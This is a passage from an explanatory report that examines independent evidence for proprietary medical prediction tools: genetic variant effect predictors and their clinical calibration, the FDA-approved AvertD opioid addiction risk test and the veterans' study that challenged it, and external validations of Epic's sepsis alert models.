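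Illumina published the comparison in *Science* in June 2023, three months before Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense, so it could not have shown that PrimateAI-3D was better than its best-known rival. When Farh cited the comparison in November 2025 as evidence of Illumina's lead, AlphaMissense had been public for two years.

In *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (2024), academic researchers Tabet, Kuang and colleagues compared 24 predictors, including AlphaMissense, by how well their scores for rare missense variants matched carriers' traits, such as blood test results. AlphaMissense ranked first in both UK Biobank and All of Us, a large American research cohort. It is therefore hard to accept a claim that another predictor is the best if the comparison behind it left out AlphaMissense.

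Farh also wrote that SpliceAI is 95% accurate, compared with 22% to 30% for earlier tools. That figure measures how well it finds the places where cells normally cut RNA, not how well it predicts what a variant does to those places, which is harder.

### Blinded challenges and laboratory measurements

The surest way to prevent circularity is to test programs on results that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), which began in 2010 and included 50 challenges in its first five rounds, does this. Researchers who have measured the effects of variants hold back their results, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the two. A company can enter without revealing its code or weights because the organisers need only its predictions.

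In one prediction challenge, teams had to predict how active an enzyme would be with each of 163 missense variants. Failure of this enzyme causes Sanfilippo syndrome, a fatal childhood disease. Clark, Kasak and colleagues (2019) assessed the 17 sets of predictions and found that the best had a correlation of 0.61 with the measured activity, where 1 would be perfect. The leading methods' predictions matched each other more closely than they matched the measurements. Agreement among three predictors therefore gives a laboratory much less evidence than three independent results would.

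AlphaGenome's developers report a correlation of 0.65 on data from the fifth round of the CAGI challenge, about 6% better than the best competing model. The answers were already public, so this is an ordinary benchmark score rather than a blind test result.

Laboratories can also test thousands of variants at once through deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make nearly every possible single change to a protein and measure how well each version works in cells. In *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance*, Livesey and Marsh (2025) used such measurements for 36 human proteins to compare 97 predictors. Predictors that did well on the laboratory data also tended to classify clinical variants well, especially if they had not been trained on clinical labels. Researchers can therefore use laboratory data to rank predictors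 without most of the circularity, although a variant that impairs a protein in the laboratory does not always cause disease.

Google DeepMind has used similar tests. AlphaMissense beat its rivals on measurements from 25 proteins, but its average rank correlation of nearly 0.5 leaves much of the variation unexplained. According to Switzerland Omics, the AVI score did best in eight of ten experiments in which researchers edited the genome of living cells. The Atlas team and its collaborators also made 796 variants in part of DNM1, a gene linked to severe epilepsy, and measured splicing in five cell types. They scored the programs with a measure in which 1 is perfect and false alarms count heavily. AlphaGenome scored 0.943 and SpliceAI, then seven years old, scored 0.940.

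Even this near-tie may overstate AlphaGenome's performance. The collaborators chose the region because the AVI score had led them to a disease-causing variant there, so they already knew that the program worked at that spot. Switzerland Omics wants a larger test on uncertain variants, with the predictions fixed before anyone measures the effects, which seems reasonable for a resource that covers 9 billion variants.

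The Atlas team also tested its scores on 54,189 UK Biobank participants, looking for groups of rare variants linked to the levels of 2,028 blood proteins. Keeping only the top 1% of variants by predicted effect produced 22% more findings outside protein-coding regions. Near the gene PLA2G7, this filter cut 526 variants to four and turned a borderline signal into a very strong one. The scores help researchers find promising variants, but the AVI score also uses AlphaMissense and evolutionary data, so its success does not show that AlphaGenome predicted the right mechanism.

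### Calibrating scores for clinical use

A good ranking does not tell a laboratory how many points a score deserves. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, worked out a way to decide. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) took ClinVar variants with confident labels, removed those that had trained the programs under test, and calculated how often variants with similar scores were pathogenic. They then adjusted the results to a realistic starting point, estimating that about 4.4% of rare missense variants are pathogenic. The calculation uses odds:

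odds after seeing the score = odds before × strength of the evidence.

The starting odds that the variant is pathogenic are 0.044 / 0.956, or about 0.046. Strong evidence multiplies them by 33.5, giving odds of 1.54, or a 61% chance.

Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AlphaMissense and two other new programs in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. They reused the 2022 set of variants, whose labels are older than AlphaMissense, so its scores could not have influenced them. (Earlier programs could have, and predictors tend to agree.) These are the AlphaMissense scores they found necessary for each level of evidence:

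| Evidence that a variant is pathogenic | Points | Odds multiplied by | Resulting chance | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% | 0.792 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% | 0.906 |
| Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% | 0.990 |
| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% | Not reached |

Google DeepMind's cut-off for AlphaMissense is much lower than ClinGen's. According to Google DeepMind's *File descriptions* (2023), the program labels a variant likely pathogenic if it scores above 0.564, and users can read the score as the probability that the variant is pathogenic. ClinGen cautiously estimates that a variant scoring 0.792 has about a 10% chance of being pathogenic. A variant that scores 0.7 is "likely pathogenic" in the AlphaMissense table but gets no points under the ClinGen thresholds.

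Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how common pathogenic variants are. Google DeepMind chose a cut-off at which 90% of the flagged variants in a database of known disease variants were pathogenic. If half of the variants in such a database are pathogenic, being flagged multiplies a variant's odds of being pathogenic by nine. Where only 4.4% of variants are pathogenic, about 29% of those flagged at the same cut-off would then be pathogenic.

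All three new programs could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic and moderate evidence that it is benign, though sometimes for only a few variants. At best, they performed modestly better than four older programs that ClinGen had recommended. ClinGen advises laboratories to choose one program in advance and stick with it, so that they can't pick whichever score suits a case.

PrimateAI-3D was not among the three programs calibrated in 2025. SpliceAI has had ClinGen thresholds since 2023. A score of at least 0.2 supports a pathogenic classification, and a score of 0.1 or less counts against it. AlphaGenome's scores can't yet be used this way in a clinical report because the terms for its free scores prohibit using them for clinical decisions, as Google DeepMind's *FAQs* confirm.

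## AvertD: an FDA-approved genetic test for opioid addiction risk

AvertD is a genetic test that estimates an adult's risk of opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). It is for patients about to receive their first prescription of opioid pills for short-term pain, for example before planned surgery. An undisclosed algorithm calculates a risk score from the patient's versions of 15 named genetic variants. Unlike GeneSight, which Myriad sells without FDA review, AvertD went through the agency's strictest kind of review. The FDA approved it in December 2023, although its own advisers had voted 11 to 2 against the test. The approval made a good deal of clinical data public but not the algorithm, so geneticists who wanted to check the test had to build a substitute, which identified addiction barely better than chance.

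### From a cheek swab to a risk category

AutoGenomics, part of SOLVD Health, makes the test. A laboratory takes DNA from a cheek swab and reads which version of each of the 15 variants the patient has. Two are in the gene for the mu opioid receptor, the main target of opioid drugs, and several others affect how the brain handles dopamine or serotonin. The algorithm produces a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.33 or more means "Elevated Genetic Risk", and anything lower means "Non-Elevated Genetic Risk".

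Twin studies are part of the case for such a test. SOLVD Health's *AvertD* (2022), a briefing for the FDA's advisers, cites an estimate that about half of the risk of opioid use disorder is genetic. That estimate covers the whole genome, so it does not show that the test's 15 variants can capture much of the risk.

### What premarket approval made public

Premarket approval is the FDA's route for devices in its highest risk class. The company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. When the FDA approves a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Most AI devices take an easier route called clearance.

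For AvertD, that document is the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2023). The 37-page summary names the variants, describes the laboratory tests and breaks down the clinical results by age, sex, race and type of clinic. In one laboratory test, 6,507 of 6,510 readings matched standard DNA sequencing. AvertD therefore reads the variants accurately, but this result doesn't show whether the variants predict addiction.

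The summary barely explains how the algorithm works, mentioning only that the developers used data from people known to have the disorder and people known not to have it. AutoGenomics' *AvertD Package Insert* (2023) adds that the development sample contained 1,381 people, 479 with the disorder and 902 without it. According to the 2022 briefing, the company used machine learning, compared several models in proprietary software, chose the most accurate and locked it after further testing. None of the three documents gives the formula or the weights.

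The briefing and the package insert also give different figures for the sample. The briefing describes more than 1,700 people, about half of them with the disorder, whereas the insert describes 1,381, of whom 35% had it. The company set aside 20% of its data for testing, and 1,381 is 80% of about 1,726, so the insert may count only the people used for training. Even then, the proportions would not match unless nearly everyone set aside had the disorder.

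### The clinical study

The company tested the locked algorithm on people who had first taken prescription opioids between 1 and 51 years earlier. Ten American sites enrolled 812 of them in 2019 and early 2020, and a clinician assessed whether each had opioid use disorder. A statistician reviewed 689 and selected 385 for analysis, balancing age, sex, time since first exposure and history of addiction. The test gave a valid result for 381:

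| | With the disorder | Without the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 144 | 43 |
| Non-elevated risk | 30 | 164 |

Sensitivity was 82.76% (144 of 174) and specificity was 79.23% (164 of 207), both well above the targets the company had set in advance. Laboratory staff did not know who had the disorder, and the clinicians did not know the test results.

The study's weakness was its mix of participants. Two addiction treatment centres supplied 133 of the 174 people with the disorder, but only 10 of the 207 without it. About 95% of the people with the disorder at those centres had a severe form. Sensitivity was 86% there and 71% elsewhere, although the second figure is based on only 41 people. Most of the comparison group had no history of any substance use disorder. Distinguishing people with severe addiction from people without any addiction is easier than sorting the mixed group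 of patients a surgeon sees.

Inherited variants do not change, so testing people after they had become addicted is a smaller problem than it sounds. But the study could not show how often patients with an elevated result later develop the disorder. AutoGenomics acknowledges in the insert that nobody had yet evaluated the test in people who had not developed the disorder.

### What an elevated result means for a patient

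In the study, 77% of the people with an elevated result had the disorder, but only because nearly half of all the participants did. The insert cites a national survey in which about 1% of respondents had it, and also gives figures for a rate of 5%. The FDA's advisers thought the rate might lie anywhere from 1% to 10%. Taking the company's sensitivity and specificity at face value, 1,000 patients would get these results:

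| Share who develop the disorder | Flagged, will develop it | Flagged, will not | Positive predictive value | Risk after a non-elevated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 206 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 41 | 197 | 17.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 83 | 187 | 30.7% | 2.4% |

Even at 5% prevalence, about five in six patients with an elevated result would never develop the disorder. Some of them might go without pain relief they need. A non-elevated result could also reassure a patient who is at risk for non-genetic reasons.

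The FDA summary overstates the test's performance by saying that an elevated result is 18 times more likely in a patient who will develop opioid use disorder than in one who will not. The correct figure is about four (82.76% divided by 20.77%). The 18 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having the disorder after an elevated result with the odds after a non-elevated one. The company's 2022 briefing contains the same mistake in nearly the same words. Readers can catch the error because the summary also prints the underlying counts.

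### Approval over the advisers' objections

According to an FDA briefing paper (2022), the agency gave an 11-variant version of the test breakthrough status in 2018, but declined the company's first application in August 2021 and upheld that decision on appeal. The company applied again in June 2022 with more information from participants' medical records. It needed this information partly because the study sites had used four different enrolment forms, two of which set no upper limit on how long a participant could have taken opioids.

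The agency then consulted an outside panel, and 11 of the 13 voting members concluded that the test's probable benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel* (2022) gives their reasons. Members doubted that the 15 variants predict the disorder, and thought recruitment from treatment centres might have biased the study. More than 90% of participants were white. Members also asked what a doctor would do with the result, since doctors should already be limiting opioids for every patient. The panel thought the test was detecting opioid use disorder rather than other psychiatric conditions, which it found promising, but it wanted confirmation.

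After the vote, the company changed the report to show the numerical score and added a boxed warning that doctors should not rely on the test alone. The FDA approved this version, citing the urgency of the opioid crisis and the lack of any approved alternative. It judged that training for doctors and clearer labelling would reduce the risks, and that a follow-up study could resolve the remaining uncertainty. This approach is defensible for a promising device in an emergency, but it put the test on sale before anyone had answered the panel's main question.

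### How ancestry can pass for genetic risk

Geneticists also raised the problem of population stratification. Some variants are more common in one ancestry group than another. If a diagnosis is also more common in that group, for whatever reason, a variant can seem to predict the diagnosis without affecting it.

Suppose a study includes 1,000 people from each of two groups, and a certain variant has no effect on the risk of a diagnosis. In group A, 80% carry the variant and 20% have the diagnosis. In group B, 20% carry the variant and 5% have the diagnosis.

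| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers with the diagnosis | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Non-carriers with the diagnosis | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

In the combined data, carriers are about twice as likely to have the diagnosis, but within each group the variant makes no difference. A model trained on the combined data would learn to flag people from group A. The difference between the groups might come from poverty, doctors' diagnostic habits or where the researchers recruited. The usual remedy is to compare people within each ancestry group or to adjust for their overall genetic similarity.

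AvertD's development sample was vulnerable to this problem. According to the insert, 42% of the white participants had the disorder, compared with 36% of the African American participants and 8% of those in a category that included Asian and multiracial people. An algorithm could improve its score on this sample by learning which variants are common among people in that last category.

Alexander Hatoum and other geneticists demonstrated the danger in 2021, using the example of opioid use disorder. They found that machine-learning models built on such variants picked up ancestry. Randomly chosen variants that were equally common produced a similar bias, and the problem appeared even when the trait was simulated at random. According to a letter to the FDA described in *FDA criticized for approval of genetic test for opioid addiction risk* (Eglovitch, 2024), the 15 variants did no better than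 chance with proper controls for ancestry.

### The test on 452,664 veterans

In January 2025, Davis, Jinwala and colleagues, including Hatoum, published a much larger check, *Utility of Candidate Genes From an Algorithm Designed to Predict Genetic Risk*. It used DNA and health records from 452,664 US veterans who had filled an opioid prescription, 33,669 of whom had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

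The team first looked at each variant separately. Thirteen of the 15 were associated with the disorder before adjustment for ancestry, but only three were afterward. Five of the ten that dropped out had reversed direction, so a version that had seemed to raise the risk now seemed to lower it, or vice versa. This matters because the algorithm relies on each variant's direction.

Together, the 15 variants explained 0.40% of the variation in who had the disorder. Age and sex, which any clinic already knows, explained 3.27%, about eight times as much. The AUROC was 0.54 for the variants and 0.66 for age and sex.

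The team then trained machine-learning models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The team used equal numbers of people with and without the disorder, so random guessing would be right half the time. They also trained models to tell ancestry groups apart using the same variants.

| Task | Information used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the disorder, all veterans | 15 variants | 52.83% |
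| Identify the disorder, European ancestry only | 15 variants | 50.65% |
| Identify the disorder, African ancestry only | 15 variants | 50.53% |
| Identify the disorder, all veterans | Age and sex | 59.49% |
| Tell European from African ancestry | 15 variants | 90.22% |

The variants were good at identifying ancestry but only slightly better than guessing at identifying addiction, and that small advantage disappeared within ancestry groups. In the full test sample, the models had a sensitivity of 50.72% and a specificity of 54.95%. If 5% of patients develop the disorder, a positive result at that accuracy would raise a patient's estimated risk from 5% to 5.6%. With the company's figures for sensitivity and specificity, it would rise to 17.3%.

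### What the stand-in could not settle

Davis and colleagues did not test AvertD itself. Because the algorithm is proprietary, they combined two flexible models with a simpler one chosen to approximate the company's method. The real algorithm may weight the variants differently and perform better.

AvertD is unlikely to do much better, though. It uses the same 15 variants as the stand-in, which was trained on roughly 25,000 people with the disorder, compared with 479 in the sample described in the insert. Flexible models can also detect variants that matter only in combination. If the variants contained enough information for a sensitivity of 83%, models trained on so many people should have found some of it.

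The veterans' study also had weaknesses. Diagnosis codes in health records are less reliable than the clinical assessments in the company's study. About 90% of the veterans were men, their average age was 61, and the team had to infer seven of the 15 variants from neighbouring DNA. Some of the researchers also hold patents on related genetic methods. But the result was nearly the same under a stricter definition of the disorder, and in an analysis restricted to people who had taken opioids for 4 to 30 days, the group closest to AvertD's intended patients.

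Ancestry does not fully explain the company's better results either. Among the white participants in its clinical study, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 80%, almost the same as for all participants. Finer differences in ancestry could still have contributed, as could the choice of participants. The insert gives only the United States as the source of the development sample, so readers cannot check whether the same clinics supplied both samples.

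The company could largely settle the matter by running the real algorithm on the veterans' DNA, which it could do without revealing the formula. It could even publish a table of every possible score. Each of the 15 variants comes in three versions, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations, a fifth of the number of variants in Google DeepMind's public AlphaMissense table. But a complete table of AvertD scores would let competitors copy the test, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer testing the veterans' DNA.

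### Calls for withdrawal and the test in 2026

On April 4, 2024, 31 physicians, researchers and public health advocates asked the FDA to revoke its approval of AvertD. According to Eglovitch, they wrote that mainstream genetics had abandoned AvertD's approach of starting from a few variants in genes that seem relevant, and that even the roughly six million markers in the largest whole-genome studies cannot predict opioid use disorder in a clinically useful way. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that supports the second claim. Scores built from variants across the genome explain 3.74% of the variation in risk, compared with 41.32% for social and demographic factors.

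SOLVD Health replied that a blinded study at several sites had clinically validated the test, that the test could be a critical tool for physicians, and that further studies were under way. Blinding protects against staff adjusting a diagnosis to fit a result, but it doesn't address the panel's complaint, which was about how the company chose its participants. In October, Hatoum, Davis and colleagues (2024) also criticized the test in a letter in a psychiatry journal, *Concerns about genetic risk testing for opioid use disorder*.

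AvertD is still on sale. In April 2026, SOLVD Health announced that the test was available nationwide and that the FDA had approved the use of blood samples as well as cheek swabs. The company also said that the test does not predict individual outcomes or attempt to. Any risk score gives only probabilities, but AvertD's sole purpose is to inform an individual patient's prescription. At least one insurer, Triple-S, classes genetic testing for this purpose as investigational in its *Medical Policy*.

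The required follow-up study could provide the missing evidence, because it tests patients before their first opioid prescription and assesses them every year for five years. The FDA asked for at least 3,000 participants, and the company plans 4,000. DecenTrialz's *AvertD Post-Approval Study*, a copy of the study's registry entry from August 2025, lists one site, in Indianapolis, and a duration of 363 weeks (about seven years). TrialX's *AvertD Post-Approval Study* listed the study as still recruiting in May 2026, so final results are unlikely before the early 2030s.

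Even then, the study may be too small. If 1% of 4,000 participants develop the disorder, there will be 40 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The FDA also wants separate results for racial and ethnic groups, each of which would have fewer cases. As a condition of selling the test, the company agreed that the agency can publish interim results.

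## The Epic Sepsis Model: a hospital alert tested after it was in wide use

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems built the model into its medical-records software, which serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders published a validation of it. These hospitals already had the model's scores on file, along with each patient's outcome, and researchers at several of them used those files to test it. They did not need a substitute, as the geneticists who checked AvertD did. Much of their disagreement with Epic was about what counts as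 sepsis and when it begins.

### How version 1 scored patients

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. The software multiplies each relevant fact about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Each *x* is an item from the record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory value or a drug order, and each *w* is its weight. Epic used a "penalized" version, in which training penalizes large weights to make the model less likely to fit quirks of its training data. The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which it alerts staff, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

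Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems it did not name. It told customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that a customers-only website gave accuracy figures and details of the training. This is more than Myriad or SOLVD Health discloses to the doctors who order their tests. But the public, and researchers without access to a hospital that uses Epic, could not check anything.

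### The Michigan test

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the published figures imply these counts:

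| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

Most of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in good time anyway. An alert could have made a difference for the other 183, or one patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. In April 2020, a few weeks after the first Covid-19 patients arrived, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

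Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. Such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company also said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model.

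A hospital committee had chosen the threshold from within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. The hospital could have done little else to tune the model, because version 1's weights were fixed.

Epic's stronger argument was that the model identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Whether finding them justifies 6,971 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes. According to MedCity News (2021), the company also cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, which found the model more accurate than the warning score the hospitals were then using. That result is compatible with Michigan's, because a model can be more accurate than an older score and still miss most cases.

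### Billing codes and the onset of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so evaluators of a model must define the condition from the records. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The team counted patients as having sepsis if they met a federal surveillance definition, or if they had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other.

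Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals bill for sepsis in some patients who never meet the clinical criteria and fail to bill for it in others who do, so a model trained on billing codes learns to predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis. According to the same article, Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, so its model was learning to predict when staff would recognise the condition.

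A later result supports this explanation. Cull and colleagues (2023) tested the model at another institution, using diagnosis codes to define sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Differences between the hospitals' patients could also have contributed. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found poor sensitivity at two county emergency departments.

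### Antibiotics as a predictor

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can make it look more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and the software sends an alert at 10:20. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal criteria will count this as 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the alert.

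An antibiotic order is already in the record when the software runs, unlike a billing code added after discharge, so the model's accuracy is real. But that accuracy depends on information that came from the clinician the alert is meant to inform.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered at Michigan. They used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The team took the highest score from each stay, with three different cut-off times:

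| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Depending on which predictions are counted, the same model at the same hospital could be described as very good or as no better than guessing. Only predictions made before any order could have alerted staff to something they did not already suspect. The AUROC fell most when the team counted only predictions made before the blood culture (0.53), and hardly at all when it counted only those made before fluids (0.61). This makes sense because doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection.

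Part of the drop came from having less information earlier in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 before the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on clinicians' suspicions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied on clinicians' suspicions, but neither model predicted sepsis well that early.

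### Version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, which it said had not existed when it developed version 1. But the definition dates from 2016, so Epic could have tested version 1 against it before the 2018 release. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data.

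Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value. Training builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the software adds up their results. Unlike version 1's weighted sum, the trees can easily capture combinations of inputs, such as a laboratory value that matters only in older patients. The model has 66 inputs, which Epic selected from 900 candidates.

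Epic supplies the structure, inputs and training settings, and a hospital can train the model on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, trained its model on about 250,000 patient encounters. Two hospitals running "version 2" may have different models, so a good result at one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Results at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had tuned the model on their own data and were using it for live alerts. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases and compared the results:

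| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

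The thresholds show why a hospital cannot rely on another hospital's results. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have caught more cases at Emory but added many false alarms. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis, so staff cannot judge the risk until someone has compared past scores with outcomes at their own hospital.

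MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of the encounters tested, compared with 6.4% at Oregon).

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than ones that begin in the hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral centres, where patients were sicker and sepsis often began later.

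The study's exclusions make the model look more effective than a hospital would find it. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, which removed 30.1% of the cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that a warning would have added little, but a hospital that buys the model should know that it gives no reliable prediction for these patients.

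Two features of the study design could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Staff could see the alerts, so an alert might have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. The alert would then have helped create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched to version 2, so this effect was probably small. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis was never treated, who are the ones who most need an alert.

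Epic's own results remain hard to check. Wong and colleagues give the company's AUROC as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.84 to 0.88, citing a document on Epic's customer website. The difference is small and may have an innocent explanation, but a reader without access to that website cannot find out why the figures differ. The independent results broadly agree with the company's this time, which was not true of version 1.

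### Who does the local testing

The studies of version 2 came from large health systems with their own data scientists. A small hospital may have nobody who can extract the scores, define sepsis and compare the two. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the 2021 study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to support staff who can do this work. They warned that more complex models might be too difficult to test locally, and said that developers should in that case publish more about performance and inputs, or provide code and data on request.

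Epic's *Predictive DSI Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2025), a type of document that federal rules for health-record software required, describes software that customers get to validate a model on their own data, compare demographic groups and watch for declining performance. This should make testing much cheaper, but hospitals still have to decide which definition of sepsis and which scoring method to use, and both can change the result considerably.

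### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in 2024, so that its scores could not affect anyone's care. They then judged the same predictions on 198,494 encounters by three definitions:

- Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers use it most, and Epic trained version 2 on it.
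- SEP-1, which Medicare uses to grade hospitals, combines signs of inflammation with organ damage.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, a federal surveillance definition, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ damage.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
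| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The last two rows use thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1. Its positive predictive value was highest on Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more than twice as many cases. A vendor and a critic could support opposite conclusions with accurate figures by choosing different definitions.

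The mix of patients had at least as large an effect. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. Ward nurses deal only with admitted patients, so this lower figure is a better guide to how the alert will perform for them.

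Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test on which version 1 had done badly, counting only predictions made before staff recognised sepsis, and concluded that performance did not drop significantly. That is true of predictions made before blood cultures and antibiotics. For Sepsis-3, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, which in the Michigan data was often the earliest sign that staff were worried. In the same comparison, a measure that emphasises how many flagged patients have sepsis improved, so the patients compared were probably a sicker group, in which ranking is harder. Version 2 clearly depends less on doctors' suspicions than version 1, but it may still depend on them to some extent.

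### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

A patient who stays in the hospital for a week receives hundreds of scores. Most studies reduce them to one number, usually the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares this patient-level approach with judging each prediction separately. It uses data from 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently and without local tuning.

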